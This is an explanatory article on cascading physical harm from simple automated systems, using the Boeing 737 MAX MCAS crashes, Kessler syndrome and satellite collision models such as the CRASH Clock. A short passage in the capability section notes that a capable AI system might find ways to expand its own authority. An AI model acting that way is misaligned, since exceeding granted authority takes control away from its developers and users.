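# Cascading physical harm from simple automated systems: orbital debris and other cases

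## The argument and the terms it uses

Cascading physical harm from automated systems is large-scale damage that begins with a small error by a machine and grows because one failure sets off others. The machine can be simple. Relays that disconnect overloaded power lines, flight computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces and satellites that change course to avoid one another all act without waiting for a person, and many follow short, fixed rules. One argument in debates about AI safety is that such machines can do great physical damage without any further progress in AI. Some people who make this argument also consider these machines more dangerous than highly capable AI, a view that Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* presents for a general audience.

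The main test case is low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the Earth where most satellites fly. Thousands of satellites there already avoid collisions automatically. When a collision does happen, it leaves fragments that can strike other satellites.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Simple automated systems make errors.
2. Some of these systems hold authority over physical equipment, so an error can become a physical event before anyone has reviewed it.
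3. Some of that equipment is tightly coupled to other equipment, so a failure in one part quickly reaches the rest.
4. Therefore an error by a simple system can do damage far larger than the action that began it, and this requires no advance in AI.

The first three premises are each hard to dispute. Sensors break, programmers overlook cases, and a rule that suits ordinary conditions gives the wrong output in unusual ones. It is harder to show that a single system is error-prone, has real authority and is part of something tightly coupled, as the conclusion requires. Whether a given satellite fleet or power grid fits that description depends on engineering details.

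The conclusion is also only about what can happen. A reader could accept the whole argument and still expect little damage, because the relevant errors are rare or because engineers have built good safeguards into the equipment. The argument also implies nothing about whether more capable AI would be worse.

### Automated agents, authority and cascades

An automated agent is any system that acts without a person approving each action. The term covers both a protective relay, which opens a circuit when the current passes a set level, and a language model that operates software tools. Authority is the range and size of the actions such an agent can take without further approval.

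A cascade is a process in which one failure causes further failures, which cause more. The average number of further failures that each failure causes, *r*, can matter more than the size of the first error. The expected total, counting the first failure, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. An *r* of 0.5 gives two failures in all, 0.9 gives ten, and 0.99 gives a hundred. When *r* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and failures can keep multiplying until nothing is left to fail or something intervenes. Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create orbital debris faster than atmospheric drag removes it, is a cascade with *r* above 1.

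In a common-mode failure, many units fail together because they share the same software, data or command path, and no unit has to damage another. The usual engineering defence, installing a spare, does not protect against this. If two computers each fail once in a thousand flights for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights. If they fail because both run the same faulty program and receive the same bad input, they will fail together about once in a thousand flights.

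Adding more parts may even make matters worse. *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, draws on the work of E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced potential common-mode failures to the complexity of system designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

### Tight coupling and Perrow's theory

The term "tight coupling" also comes from Perrow's book and means a link between parts so fast or rigid that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong there, and the operators would have coped easily with any one of them alone, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made the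 situation worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow lists several marks of tight coupling. Processes cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a tightly coupled system such as a dam, where nobody can isolate a failing section, the only buffers are those that designers planned in advance. People in a loosely coupled organisation can often improvise, as when a university finds a substitute for an absent lecturer.

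The other half of the theory is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in a system with both properties. He called such accidents "normal" in his title for this reason, and described the term as "not a statement of frequency". He thought they were uncommon, even rare.

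The argument about simple automated systems uses only part of this. It requires tight coupling, because tight coupling removes the time in which a person could catch a machine's mistake, but it does not require interactive complexity. *Accidents, Normal* illustrates the distinction with a dam, which is a simple structure. When one component gives way, everyone understands what is happening, but the failure still brings down other components. A simple controller attached to something like a dam could do a great deal of harm without any mysterious interaction.

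*Beyond Normal Accidents* calls Perrow's pessimism unnecessary and proposes a different engineering approach to safety. High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's school, emphasises training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. Coupling is also partly a design choice. Perrow himself gave the example of air traffic control, which had become safer because better organisation and technical fixes had reduced its complexity and coupling.

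There is also evidence that catastrophes are harder to produce than the theory might suggest. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. *Accidents, Normal* recounts that the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other conditions, such as a nearby population without warning, did not coincide. For automated systems too, a record of near misses shows that the first steps of a disaster happen, but not how likely the full sequence is.

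### Capability, reliability and authority

Discussions of dangerous machines often confuse a system's capability, reliability and authority. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can perform. Reliability is how often it performs its task correctly in the conditions where it operates. Authority is how much it controls. A chess program that can beat every human player has very little authority, because it controls only a picture of a board. A relay performs one trivial task very reliably, but that task may cut the power to a whole district.

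A rough formula keeps them apart. Let a system act *N* times a year and err with probability *p*. Let each error do direct damage of at most *D*, and let each failure cause on average *r* others, none more damaging than the first. For *r* below 1, the expected damage per year is then at most

*N* × *p* × *D* / (1 − *r*).

Reliability determines *p*, and coupling determines *r*. Authority limits *D*, and it also limits *N* if the system may act only a set number of times before a person checks it. A controller that acts 10,000 times a year with an error rate of one in 100,000 will err about once a decade, and whether that is tolerable depends on *D* and *r*.

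Formally, the claim that a system need not be intelligent to be dangerous means that capability has no term of its own. Capability still matters indirectly. A more capable system may make fewer errors, so its owners may trust it with more. A sufficiently capable system might also find ways to expand its own authority. That possibility is a large part of the worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A relay or a flight-control routine cannot expand its authority and has only what its designers gave it.

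### A worked example: the Boeing 737 MAX

Authority can sometimes be measured. In the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the unit was degrees.

The MAX was a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines that Boeing mounted higher and further forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA (2020)), this made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air) passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, which made the column feel heavier. MCAS operated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot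 was off.

Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the original design of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds as well and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, a little more than four times the original figure. At the FAA's figure of 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement takes about nine seconds.

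MCAS could move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total, because that limit applied only to each activation. MCAS reset when a pilot used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up and then released the switch. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its new position. Two full movements would add up to 5 degrees if nobody corrected them. The FAA found that several in a row could leave the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column, which moves the elevator.

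Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with less authority for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The House Transportation Committee notes that the tanker's software draws on at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. A pilot can switch it off by pulling back on the stick. MCAS does much the same job on both aircraft, and few people would call one version more intelligent than the other.

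Engineers at Boeing noticed both weaknesses. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another wrote that a pilot could fight the system "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", though he did not regard this as a safety problem. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react in time, although the company had evidence that they might not. The House Transportation Committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's analysis also had not kept up with the increase in MCAS's authority. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts that Indonesian investigators noted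 Boeing had not tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examined repeated false activations.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the country's transport safety committee, the captain used two cut-out switches to turn off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser after three automatic nose-down movements. He turned it back on a few minutes later, and the nose-down movements resumed almost at once. He switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim. He did not tell the engineers there that he had used the switches.

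The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610 with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Within days, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure. The order did not change MCAS's authority and relied on pilots to counteract it.

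On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the left sensor gave an angle of 74.5 degrees and the right gave 15.3. This crew also used the cut-out switches, but then found that manual trim did not work.

Investigators also found fault with maintenance, crew performance and the oversight of Boeing, so MCAS was not the only cause of these deaths. But its role in both crashes was simple. It applied a short rule to one wrong sensor reading, and it had enough control over the aircraft to repeat the same action until the pilots could no longer undo it.

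Across the fleet this was a common-mode failure and not a cascade, because the Lion Air crash did not cause the Ethiopian one. Each aircraft had its own bad sensor reading, more than four months apart, and both ran a program that treated such a reading as true. "Together" therefore has to include failures that happen at different times because of one shared defect. The coupling was tight only within each aircraft, where a few seconds of stabiliser movement at low altitude left hardly any time for diagnosis. This was probably not a "normal" accident by Perrow's standard either, because he reserved the term for interactions that nobody could have anticipated, and Boeing's engineers had put both problems in writing.

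The lack of any link between aircraft is also why grounding worked. Regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software in several ways, according to the FAA. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees; on the Ethiopian flight they had differed by 59. It activates only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and a pilot's use of the trim switch no longer resets it. A further limit stops the stabiliser before it moves too far for the elevator to control the aircraft.

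The revised MCAS kept the maximum of 2.5 degrees per activation. That limit had grown fourfold in 2016, but it was apparently acceptable once MCAS could no longer repeat the movement indefinitely or act on one sensor alone. Using a second sensor made the system more reliable. The other two changes reduced its authority and would still protect an aircraft if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

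### Four questions for each case

Satellites, power grids, data centres and language-model agents have little in common as machines. The 737 MAX suggests four questions that make them comparable.

1. **What authority did the system have?** The nominal limit on a single action can mislead, as 2.5 degrees did. The useful figure is how far the system could go before a person or a separate safeguard had to agree.

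2. **What spread the failure?** In a cascade the damage itself travels, so breaking the links between units helps. In a common-mode failure the units may have no physical connection, and the remedy is to correct or withdraw whatever they share. Some events involve both.

3. **What stopped it?** It may have been a limit in the design, a person with a switch, or simply the lack of anything further to break. The cut-out switches saved one Lion Air flight and did not save the Ethiopian one, so a stop that has worked once is weak evidence that it will work again.

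4. **Could anyone undo the damage?** Early in each flight the pilots could still trim the stabiliser back, and later they could not. Boeing could repair the software and return the fleet to service, but nothing could reverse the 346 deaths. For equipment that nobody can ground or reach for repair, the point at which an error becomes permanent may come much sooner.

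## How a chain of satellite collisions would develop

When a satellite breaks up, its fragments stay in orbit, moving at several kilometres per second. In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA's Johnson Space Center argued that collisions would increase as the number of satellites rose, and that each collision would release fragments that made the next one more likely. A belt of debris would grow around the Earth, much as the asteroid belt did according to some theories. Spacecraft might then encounter debris more often than meteoroids.

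Kessler credits the name "Kessler syndrome" to John Gabbard, a colleague at the air defence command NORAD who kept an unofficial record of satellite break-ups. Until the late 1970s, most specialists believed that NORAD was tracking every man-made object in orbit and that these objects were the main collision threat.

### The collision rate

The theory starts from a formula for how often objects collide when they move at random through a region of space. Let *N* now be the number of objects and *V* the volume they share, so that their density *n* is *N*/*V*. Let *v* be their typical relative speed. The collision area σ is the target that one object presents to another, allowing for the size of both. In one second an object sweeps out a tube of volume σ*v*, which on average contains *n*σ*v* other objects. Multiplying by the number of objects, *nV*, counts every collision twice, once for each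 partner, so the formula halves the result:

collisions per second = ½ × *n*² × σ × *v* × *V*

The collision rate is proportional to the square of the density of objects. Doubling the number of objects in the same region quadruples the rate, because there are twice as many objects and each has twice as many others to hit.

Suppose 2,000 satellites and dead rocket stages share a layer 100 km thick, centred 850 km above the Earth, with a collision area of 10 square metres and a relative speed of 10 km per second. The formula gives about one collision every ten years. With 4,000 objects, it gives one every two and a half years, and with 10,000, more than two a year.

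The formula assumes that objects cannot steer and that they are spread evenly through the layer. Satellites in a modern megaconstellation, a fleet of hundreds to tens of thousands under one operator, can steer, which lowers the real collision rate, but they also bunch together, which raises it.

### Fragments, drag and the runaway condition

More frequent collisions amount to Kessler syndrome only if they create fragments faster than drag removes them. Even several hundred kilometres up, the thin air slows an object slightly, so it sinks and eventually burns up.

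The average number of further failures per failure, *r*, has a simple form here. Suppose a break-up releases *F* fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite, and each stays in the layer for a time *T*. During that time one fragment will hit *N*σ*vT*/*V* intact objects on average, so

*r* = *F* × *N* × σ × *v* × *T* / *V*

The critical number of intact objects, at which *r* reaches 1, is *V* / (*F*σ*vT*), and the critical density is that number divided by *V*. Kessler and Phillip Anz-Meador published a fuller version in 2001, which Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham has since adapted to constellations. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) takes *F* to be 112 and the impact speed to be 7.5 km per second. With those values and the same layer and collision area as before, the simple formula gives a critical number of about 2,500 if fragments stay up for a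 century and about 25,000 if they stay up for ten years.

Altitude matters so much because it largely determines *T*. The atmosphere thins rapidly with height, so drag weakens. According to *Space junk and why it's a big problem* (Dartnell, 2022), debris at 600 to 650 km is at the edge of the region that drag clears within 25 years. *The Economics of Orbit Use* (Rao and Rondina, 2022) notes that debris at 900 km can stay in orbit for centuries. A light piece with a large surface area falls sooner than a compact one at the same height.

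Lewis distinguishes two thresholds for the number of satellites, which popular accounts tend to treat as one. Above the "runaway" threshold, fragments in the model increase without limit. Above the lower "unstable" threshold but below the runaway one, they increase and then level off, possibly at a high number. The unstable threshold is lower because its calculation also includes collisions between intact satellites, which are larger targets for each other than for a small fragment. For one satellite design at 700 km, Lewis puts the unstable threshold at 4,845 satellites and the runaway threshold at 40,272.

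A cascade can grow without limit only in the equations. Real debris has a finite mass, and smaller fragments fall out of orbit faster. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, observes that a cascade must therefore eventually limit itself. The expected time in orbit drops from years to months to days as pieces shrink from the size of tennis balls to the size of sand and dust.

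### The 2009 collision

On 10 February 2009 the communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian satellite, about 790 km above Siberia. Iridium 33 had a mass of about 560 kg and Cosmos 2251 about 900 kg, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review of the field. The impact destroyed both. Orbital Radar's *Kessler Syndrome* reports about 2,000 new fragments.

Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre, so only Iridium 33, which was still working, could have moved out of the way. Its operator had no warning that singled out this encounter. SOCRATES, a public service that forecasts close approaches from tracking data, had predicted that the two satellites would pass 584 metres apart and that other pairs would pass closer. Errors in such forecasts could easily exceed that distance. Moving a satellite for every predicted miss of that size would have required constant manoeuvres,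 most of them unnecessary.

In early 2016, seven years after the collision, NASA counted roughly 1,500 fragments still in orbit out of about 2,300 that trackers had catalogued by then.

No automated agent made a mistake in this case, so it is evidence only about coupling. It shows that one break-up at this height can scatter thousands of dangerous fragments across orbits that other satellites use. It is much less clear whether those fragments have started a chain of collisions. Forethought cites European Space Agency (ESA) records of more than 650 fragmentation events in orbit, but only four confirmed collisions between catalogued objects.

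That small number is only weak evidence against a slow cascade, which would look much the same as no cascade at this stage. If *r* were exactly 1 and the fragments stayed in orbit for a century, the two satellites lost in 2009 would, on average, have caused about a third of one further break-up by now.

### Two anti-satellite tests

Governments have also made debris on purpose. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, about 850 km up. 21stCenTech's *Have You Heard Of Kessler Syndrome?* reports that the strike produced 3,000 trackable pieces, one of which hit BLITS, a Russian satellite, in 2013.

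In 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of 485 km. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that this scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules for two hours. According to eoPortal's *Orbital debris*, the debris was still causing surges of close approaches three months later.

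The Chinese test produced about twice as many trackable pieces, but altitude explains more of the difference in lasting harm. In the same 2016 count, NASA found about 2,900 of some 3,400 catalogued Chinese fragments still in orbit, nine years after the test. Debris at 485 km meets far denser air and falls out of orbit within years. The lower debris was the more immediate danger to people, though, because it had to pass through the space station's altitude of about 400 km on its way down.

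The United States pledged in 2022 never to carry out such missile tests, and 155 countries then voted for a United Nations resolution against them. It is unclear how much this reduces the risk. The economist Salter wrote in 2016 that the possibility of militaries destroying spacecraft could usually be ignored because doing so damaged a country's reputation so much, but Russia carried out its test five years later. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it has weapons in orbit.

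### Which altitudes are past the threshold

Lewis calculates that the number of active satellites in low Earth orbit rose by nearly 12,000 in the five years to July 2026. About 16,000 satellites were operating by August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *计划中的巨型卫星星座可能产生失控的空间碎片* (Wen, 2026). The catalogue of tracked objects, which includes debris, grew from about 13,000 in 2007 to more than 32,000, by Orbital Radar's count. Most fragments are too small for the catalogue. Forethought, using ESA's 2025 data, gives about 50,000 objects larger than 10 cm and around 100 million between 1 mm and 1 cm.

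Before megaconstellations were launched, some altitudes had passed the threshold for runaway collisions. Using the February 1999 satellite catalogue, Kessler and Anz-Meador found enough intact objects near 900 km and 1,400 km to exceed that threshold. A wider band, from 600 to 1,000 km, met the weaker test of instability, as Payload's *There Are Too Many Spacecraft in LEO* recounts.

Two NASA scientists, Jer-Chyi Liou and Nicholas Johnson, reached a similar result in 2008 by another method, simulating a future with no further launches. The amount of debris stayed roughly level for about 50 years and then increased, because collisions among objects already in orbit made fragments faster than drag removed them. The region between 900 and 1,000 km in altitude was the least stable.

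Lewis and Kessler repeated the threshold calculation with the March 2025 catalogue and found that the whole band between altitudes of 520 and 1,000 km exceeded the runaway threshold. Lewis now thinks this result is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation treated every object as unable to steer. A large share of the satellites belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, and could avoid collisions.

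The evidence for a chain of collisions is stronger at some altitudes than at others. The older findings for altitudes around 900 km do not depend on what the new constellations do. Around 550 km, where many working satellites fly, the same density may be tolerable as long as those satellites keep maneuvering to avoid collisions.

Lewis's 2026 model places one constellation at a time in an otherwise empty orbit and calculates how many satellites the constellation could maintain. Under the initial assumptions, China's Guowang and SpaceX's Starmind, a plan for a million orbital data centres, were the only two of 14 constellations to exceed the runaway threshold. Five more exceeded only the unstable threshold. Lewis then added two proposed constellations and adjusted some assumptions about satellite designs and lifetimes. Of these 16, six exceeded the runaway threshold, three exceeded only the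 unstable threshold and seven exceeded neither.

Size alone did not decide the outcome. One planned fleet of 528 satellites was unstable, while another of 15,000 passed.

Manoeuvring had a large effect. Lewis assumes that every avoidance manoeuvre succeeds and removes 99% of the collision risk. In his equations, the share of risk that remains is εα + 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of manoeuvres that succeed and α is the share of risk left after a successful one. He sets ε to 1 and α to 0.01, so 1% of the risk remains. If one manoeuvre in a hundred failed, about 2% would remain, and if one in ten failed, nearly 11% would remain.

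The extreme case is a constellation of 10 kg satellites that the company E-Space has proposed. It passed both tests when Lewis assumed the satellites could steer. When he assumed they had no propulsion, it exceeded the runaway threshold at every altitude above 360 km, and fewer than 100 satellites were sustainable at the highest planned altitude.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust such a simple model. Clayton Swope, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Wen that he prefers the more complex models NASA and ESA use, which follow individual satellites. The astronomer Samantha Lawler objected that the real risk may be worse, because the model leaves out existing debris and every other constellation. Both points are fair, but Swope's matters most for fleets close to a threshold, where a longer satellite lifetime or a different shape changed the result.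 It matters less for Starmind, which stayed above the runaway limit when Lewis substituted the much larger satellite that SpaceX describes.

Experts do not agree on whether Kessler syndrome has already begun. Seven experts interviewed for *Aerospace America*, a magazine for aerospace engineers, accepted the basic concept but disagreed about whether it had started, how bad it would be, and how to define it. According to *Space Sustainability*, space agencies now rely on measures of risk instead of a single tipping point.

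### The forecast of a cascade by 2040

Several news reports in autumn 2026 warned of how soon a chain of satellite collisions could develop. *מדענים מזהירים* (2026), on the Israeli news site Walla, gave 2040 as the earliest date. IFLScience's *A Space Disaster Is Coming Unless We Take Kessler Syndrome Seriously* (2026) gave a figure of "just over a decade". These dates most likely come from the work of the economists Akhil Rao and Giacomo Rondina, whose main estimate ranges from 2040 to 2184.

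Rao and Rondina model both the physics of debris and the decisions of satellite operators. They assume open access: anyone may launch into any orbit, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in effect allows. In their model, operators keep launching until they expect no profit from another satellite. Each operator considers the risk to its own satellite but not the risk that satellite adds for others, so together they launch too many.

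Rao and Rondina also assume that pieces of debris collide with one another and make more debris. Unless these collisions contribute substantially, their model rarely produces a runaway, because operators launch less as the danger grows. They argue that debris can keep multiplying after launches stop. Earlier economists had instead found that orbits would become unprofitable before they became physically unusable, and that launches would stop in time. Rao and Rondina also find that a single owner of the whole orbit, who bore all the costs, might still start a runaway if the early profits were large enough.

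The date is uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast debris creates more debris, which nobody has measured well, and on how quickly the returns from satellites grow. According to Dartnell, an earlier version of the study, which dealt with the layer between 600 and 650 km, gave a date of 2048, or 2035 if launches accelerated. Estimates that span 144 years are better evidence that a runaway is possible under open access than that it will happen at any particular time.

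Rao and Rondina define Kessler syndrome as a state from which debris will grow without limit, and 2040 is the earliest year their model enters that state. Satellites could still be working then and for a long time afterwards, so reports of a disaster in 2040 are also wrong about what the date means.

### How fast it would happen

Fragments from a real satellite break-up would spread out over a broad shell, according to New Space Economy, and would not return together as they do in the 2013 film *Gravity*. In the film, the debris comes back about every 90 minutes, which is a realistic time for one orbit. The cascade wrecks the International Space Station within hours and leaves one astronaut alive. The film also shows astronauts travelling from the Hubble Space Telescope to the space station as if the two were close together, but their altitudes differ by about 140 km.

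A real cascade would probably take decades to centuries to develop, according to the researchers who created the CRASH Clock, a measure of how soon a collision could happen if all satellites stopped manoeuvring. In remarks quoted in FOD News' *TIME Investigation*, they compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which did severe damage without ending shipping. Satellites could keep operating, but at a higher risk. The researchers add that a single collision could immediately put the orbital environment under substantial stress, even without a runaway cascade.

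This slowness complicates the use of orbital debris as an example of tight coupling. A collision is over in a fraction of a second, but the chain that follows leaves a great deal of time to intervene. According to Orbital Radar, debris models suggest that removing about five large objects a year from the crowded bands would stabilise the environment. Each removal would leave one fewer object for fragments to hit. However, somebody has to pay for the removals, and an operator that creates debris bears only a small part of the cost. *Space Sustainability* describes ignoring the problem as having been economically rational for decades.

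### What debris would do to launches and satellites

Many people fear that a cascade would trap humanity on Earth. Forethought examines this with a calculation much like the collision formula. A departing rocket presents an area of about 100 square metres and takes about 500 seconds to cross the crowded part of low Earth orbit, a band about 1,000 km deep. At present, about 10⁻¹¹ lethal pieces of debris cross each square metre per second. Multiplying the area, time and debris rate gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one lost rocket in every two million launches.

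Forethought estimates the danger after a severe accidental cascade in steps. Breaking up current and future satellites would make it 100 to 1,000 times greater than today. Grinding all the fragments down to the most harmful size, between 1 mm and 1 cm, would multiply it by another 400. Forethought applies a further factor of 50 to allow for heavier launch traffic than assumed in the note. Its final range is about 5,000 to 5 million times today's danger. Forethought chooses 500,000, which it considers close to the worst case.

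Each launch would then suffer 0.25 lethal collisions on average, so about 78% of rockets would get through. Operators would have to launch about 1.28 rockets for each success, making each success about 28% more expensive. Forethought writes in its summary that launches would become "negligibly more costly", which does not fit this figure well. The figure also leaves out the value of the payload. Few space agencies would put a crew on a rocket with a 22% chance of destruction.

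On these assumptions, launches would remain possible, but only narrowly. At the top of Forethought's range, 5 million times today's danger, a rocket would meet 2.5 lethal pieces of debris on average. Only about 8% of rockets would get through, so each success would take about 12 attempts. Forethought acknowledges that at a debris density not far above its chosen estimate, launches would become infeasible without better protection. But the calculation does not account for shielding or debris removal, and drag would clear the smallest pieces first. The conclusion that an accidental cascade would not close off space is plausible, though it comes from a rough model that multiplies several guesses together.

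Satellites would fare much worse than rockets, because they stay in the debris for years. Forethought estimates that a satellite unable to manoeuvre currently has between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance per year of being destroyed by debris. Multiplying that by 500,000 gives 50 to 500 lethal collisions a year, so the satellite would last between less than a day and about a week. Dodging would not help much, because pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm, which are too small to track, already cause more than 95% of mission-ending collisions.

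The main harm from a cascade would be the loss of satellites and the services they provide. Forethought does not expect the economic loss to be catastrophic. It worries more about losing the satellites that detect missile launches and verify arms control agreements, because without them a government might find a nuclear first strike more attractive.

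## What happens if satellites stop avoiding each other

Operators prevent collisions in the busiest parts of low Earth orbit by steering their satellites. If a fault in control software left thousands of satellites switched on but unable to change course, they would continue along their orbits, and nothing would break immediately. The damage would depend on whether two of them collided before engineers restored control, and on what the fragments hit afterwards.

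### The CRASH Clock

In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) proposed the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) as a measure of how much time the engineers would have. It is the expected time to a possible collision in low Earth orbit if all manoeuvres stopped. It covers every tracked object, including dead satellites, rocket stages and catalogued debris. In the revised 2026 version of the paper, the clock fell from 164 days in January 2018, before the launch of the megaconstellations, to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026.

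The clock value is an average, so a collision could come much sooner or later. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the clock value. The table applies this formula to values from the paper and from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, which the researchers update.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
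|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The same formula works for an outage of any length. At the clock's May 2026 value, the chance of a collision would be about 10% if satellites could not manoeuvre for six hours, and about 94% if they could not for a week. The researchers suggest treating a collision chance above 50% within 24 hours as the danger zone. The clock would have to fall below about 1.4 days for the chance to be that high.

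The 17% is the chance of a collision anywhere among all the tracked objects. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* mistakenly describes it as the risk to the average satellite. With about 13,000 satellites in orbit and two objects in each collision, the average satellite's chance would be at most about one in 35,000 for that day.

Aaron Rosengren, an aerospace engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who was not part of the team, told Scientific American that "the exact number matters less than the trend". The number depends heavily on the distance chosen for counting a pass between two objects.

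### How close counts as a collision

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single layer. Starlink's densest layer is about 30 km thick and centred 550 km above the Earth, which gives it a volume of about 18 billion cubic kilometres. Thiele and colleagues take an average density of one satellite per 5 million cubic kilometres, or about 3,600 satellites. They assume a collision area of 300 square metres and a relative speed of 10 km per second. Putting these values into the collision-rate formula for objects that cannot steer gives about 1.1 collisions per million seconds. That is 0.09 a day, or one collision every 11 days in this layer alone. (The per-second rate printed in the revised paper does not match its per-day rate, but the inputs support the 11 days.)

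The first version of the paper, from December 2025, counted each pair of satellites twice because its formula left out a division by two. It gave 5.3 days for this layer. For all of low Earth orbit in June 2025, it gave 2.8 days, a figure repeated in news reports such as Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another*. The researchers revised the paper after comments from other specialists.

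Using a collision area of 300 square metres means counting every pass in which the centres of two satellites come within 10 metres of each other as a collision. The standard clock uses that distance for two intact objects, 5 metres for an intact object and a piece of debris, and 10 centimetres for two pieces of debris. Some of those passes would be narrow misses. When Thiele and colleagues used 4.8 and 2.4 metres instead of 10 and 5, the collision areas shrank by a factor of about 4.3, and the June 2025 clock lengthened from 5.5 to 23 days. The chance of a collision within 24 hours fell from 17% to about 4%.

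The smaller distances lengthen the 2018 value to 701 days, but the clock fell by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025 with either set of distances, which supports Rosengren's point.

Later work suggests that the shorter values are more accurate for today's fleets. In *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) estimated collision areas from the satellites' dimensions. Their formula gives about 570 square metres for a pair of newer Starlink satellites, each about 29 metres long with its solar panels, and about 84 square metres for a pair of older ones. With no manoeuvring, they calculated a clock of about 4 days for January 2026, close to the 3.8 days on the Outer Space Institute page. Their method treats each satellite as a solid box, including the gaps around its solar panels, so their clock may also be slightly too short.

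The formula also assumes that satellites are placed at random within each layer. Real constellations fly in patterns that keep their own satellites apart, and these patterns would take some time to break down if the satellites stopped steering. To test whether this matters, Thiele and colleagues ran a simulation that started from the actual orbits. It produced an approach within 100 metres every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes from the formula. In the first three hours, a piece of debris came within 30 metres of a satellite. The team ran only one such simulation, but it gives little reason to expect the patterns to provide much protection.

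The clock understates the risk in one respect, because it excludes objects too small to track. Stuff's *crash clock measures chance of satellite collisions* (2026), an article by the same researchers, puts the number of potentially lethal untracked pieces at more than a million.

The clock also measures only the time to a first collision. *'Crash Clock' reveals how soon satellite collisions would occur* warns that this collision might set off a cascade that quickly makes space unusable. Thiele and colleagues reject that reading and say the clock does not measure the start of a runaway cascade.

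### A model of near-total failure

Petersen and colleagues modeled what happens after the first collision. They were studying nuclear war, but their results are useful here because the bomb in their model leaves nearly every satellite in orbit but unable to steer.

The one-megaton bomb explodes 500 km above the South Atlantic. Its X-rays immediately disable 2.9% of about 13,300 satellites. Electrons from the radioactive debris then become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and the satellites pass through them repeatedly. A quarter of the fleet has failed after one day, 78% after three days and 98% after a week.

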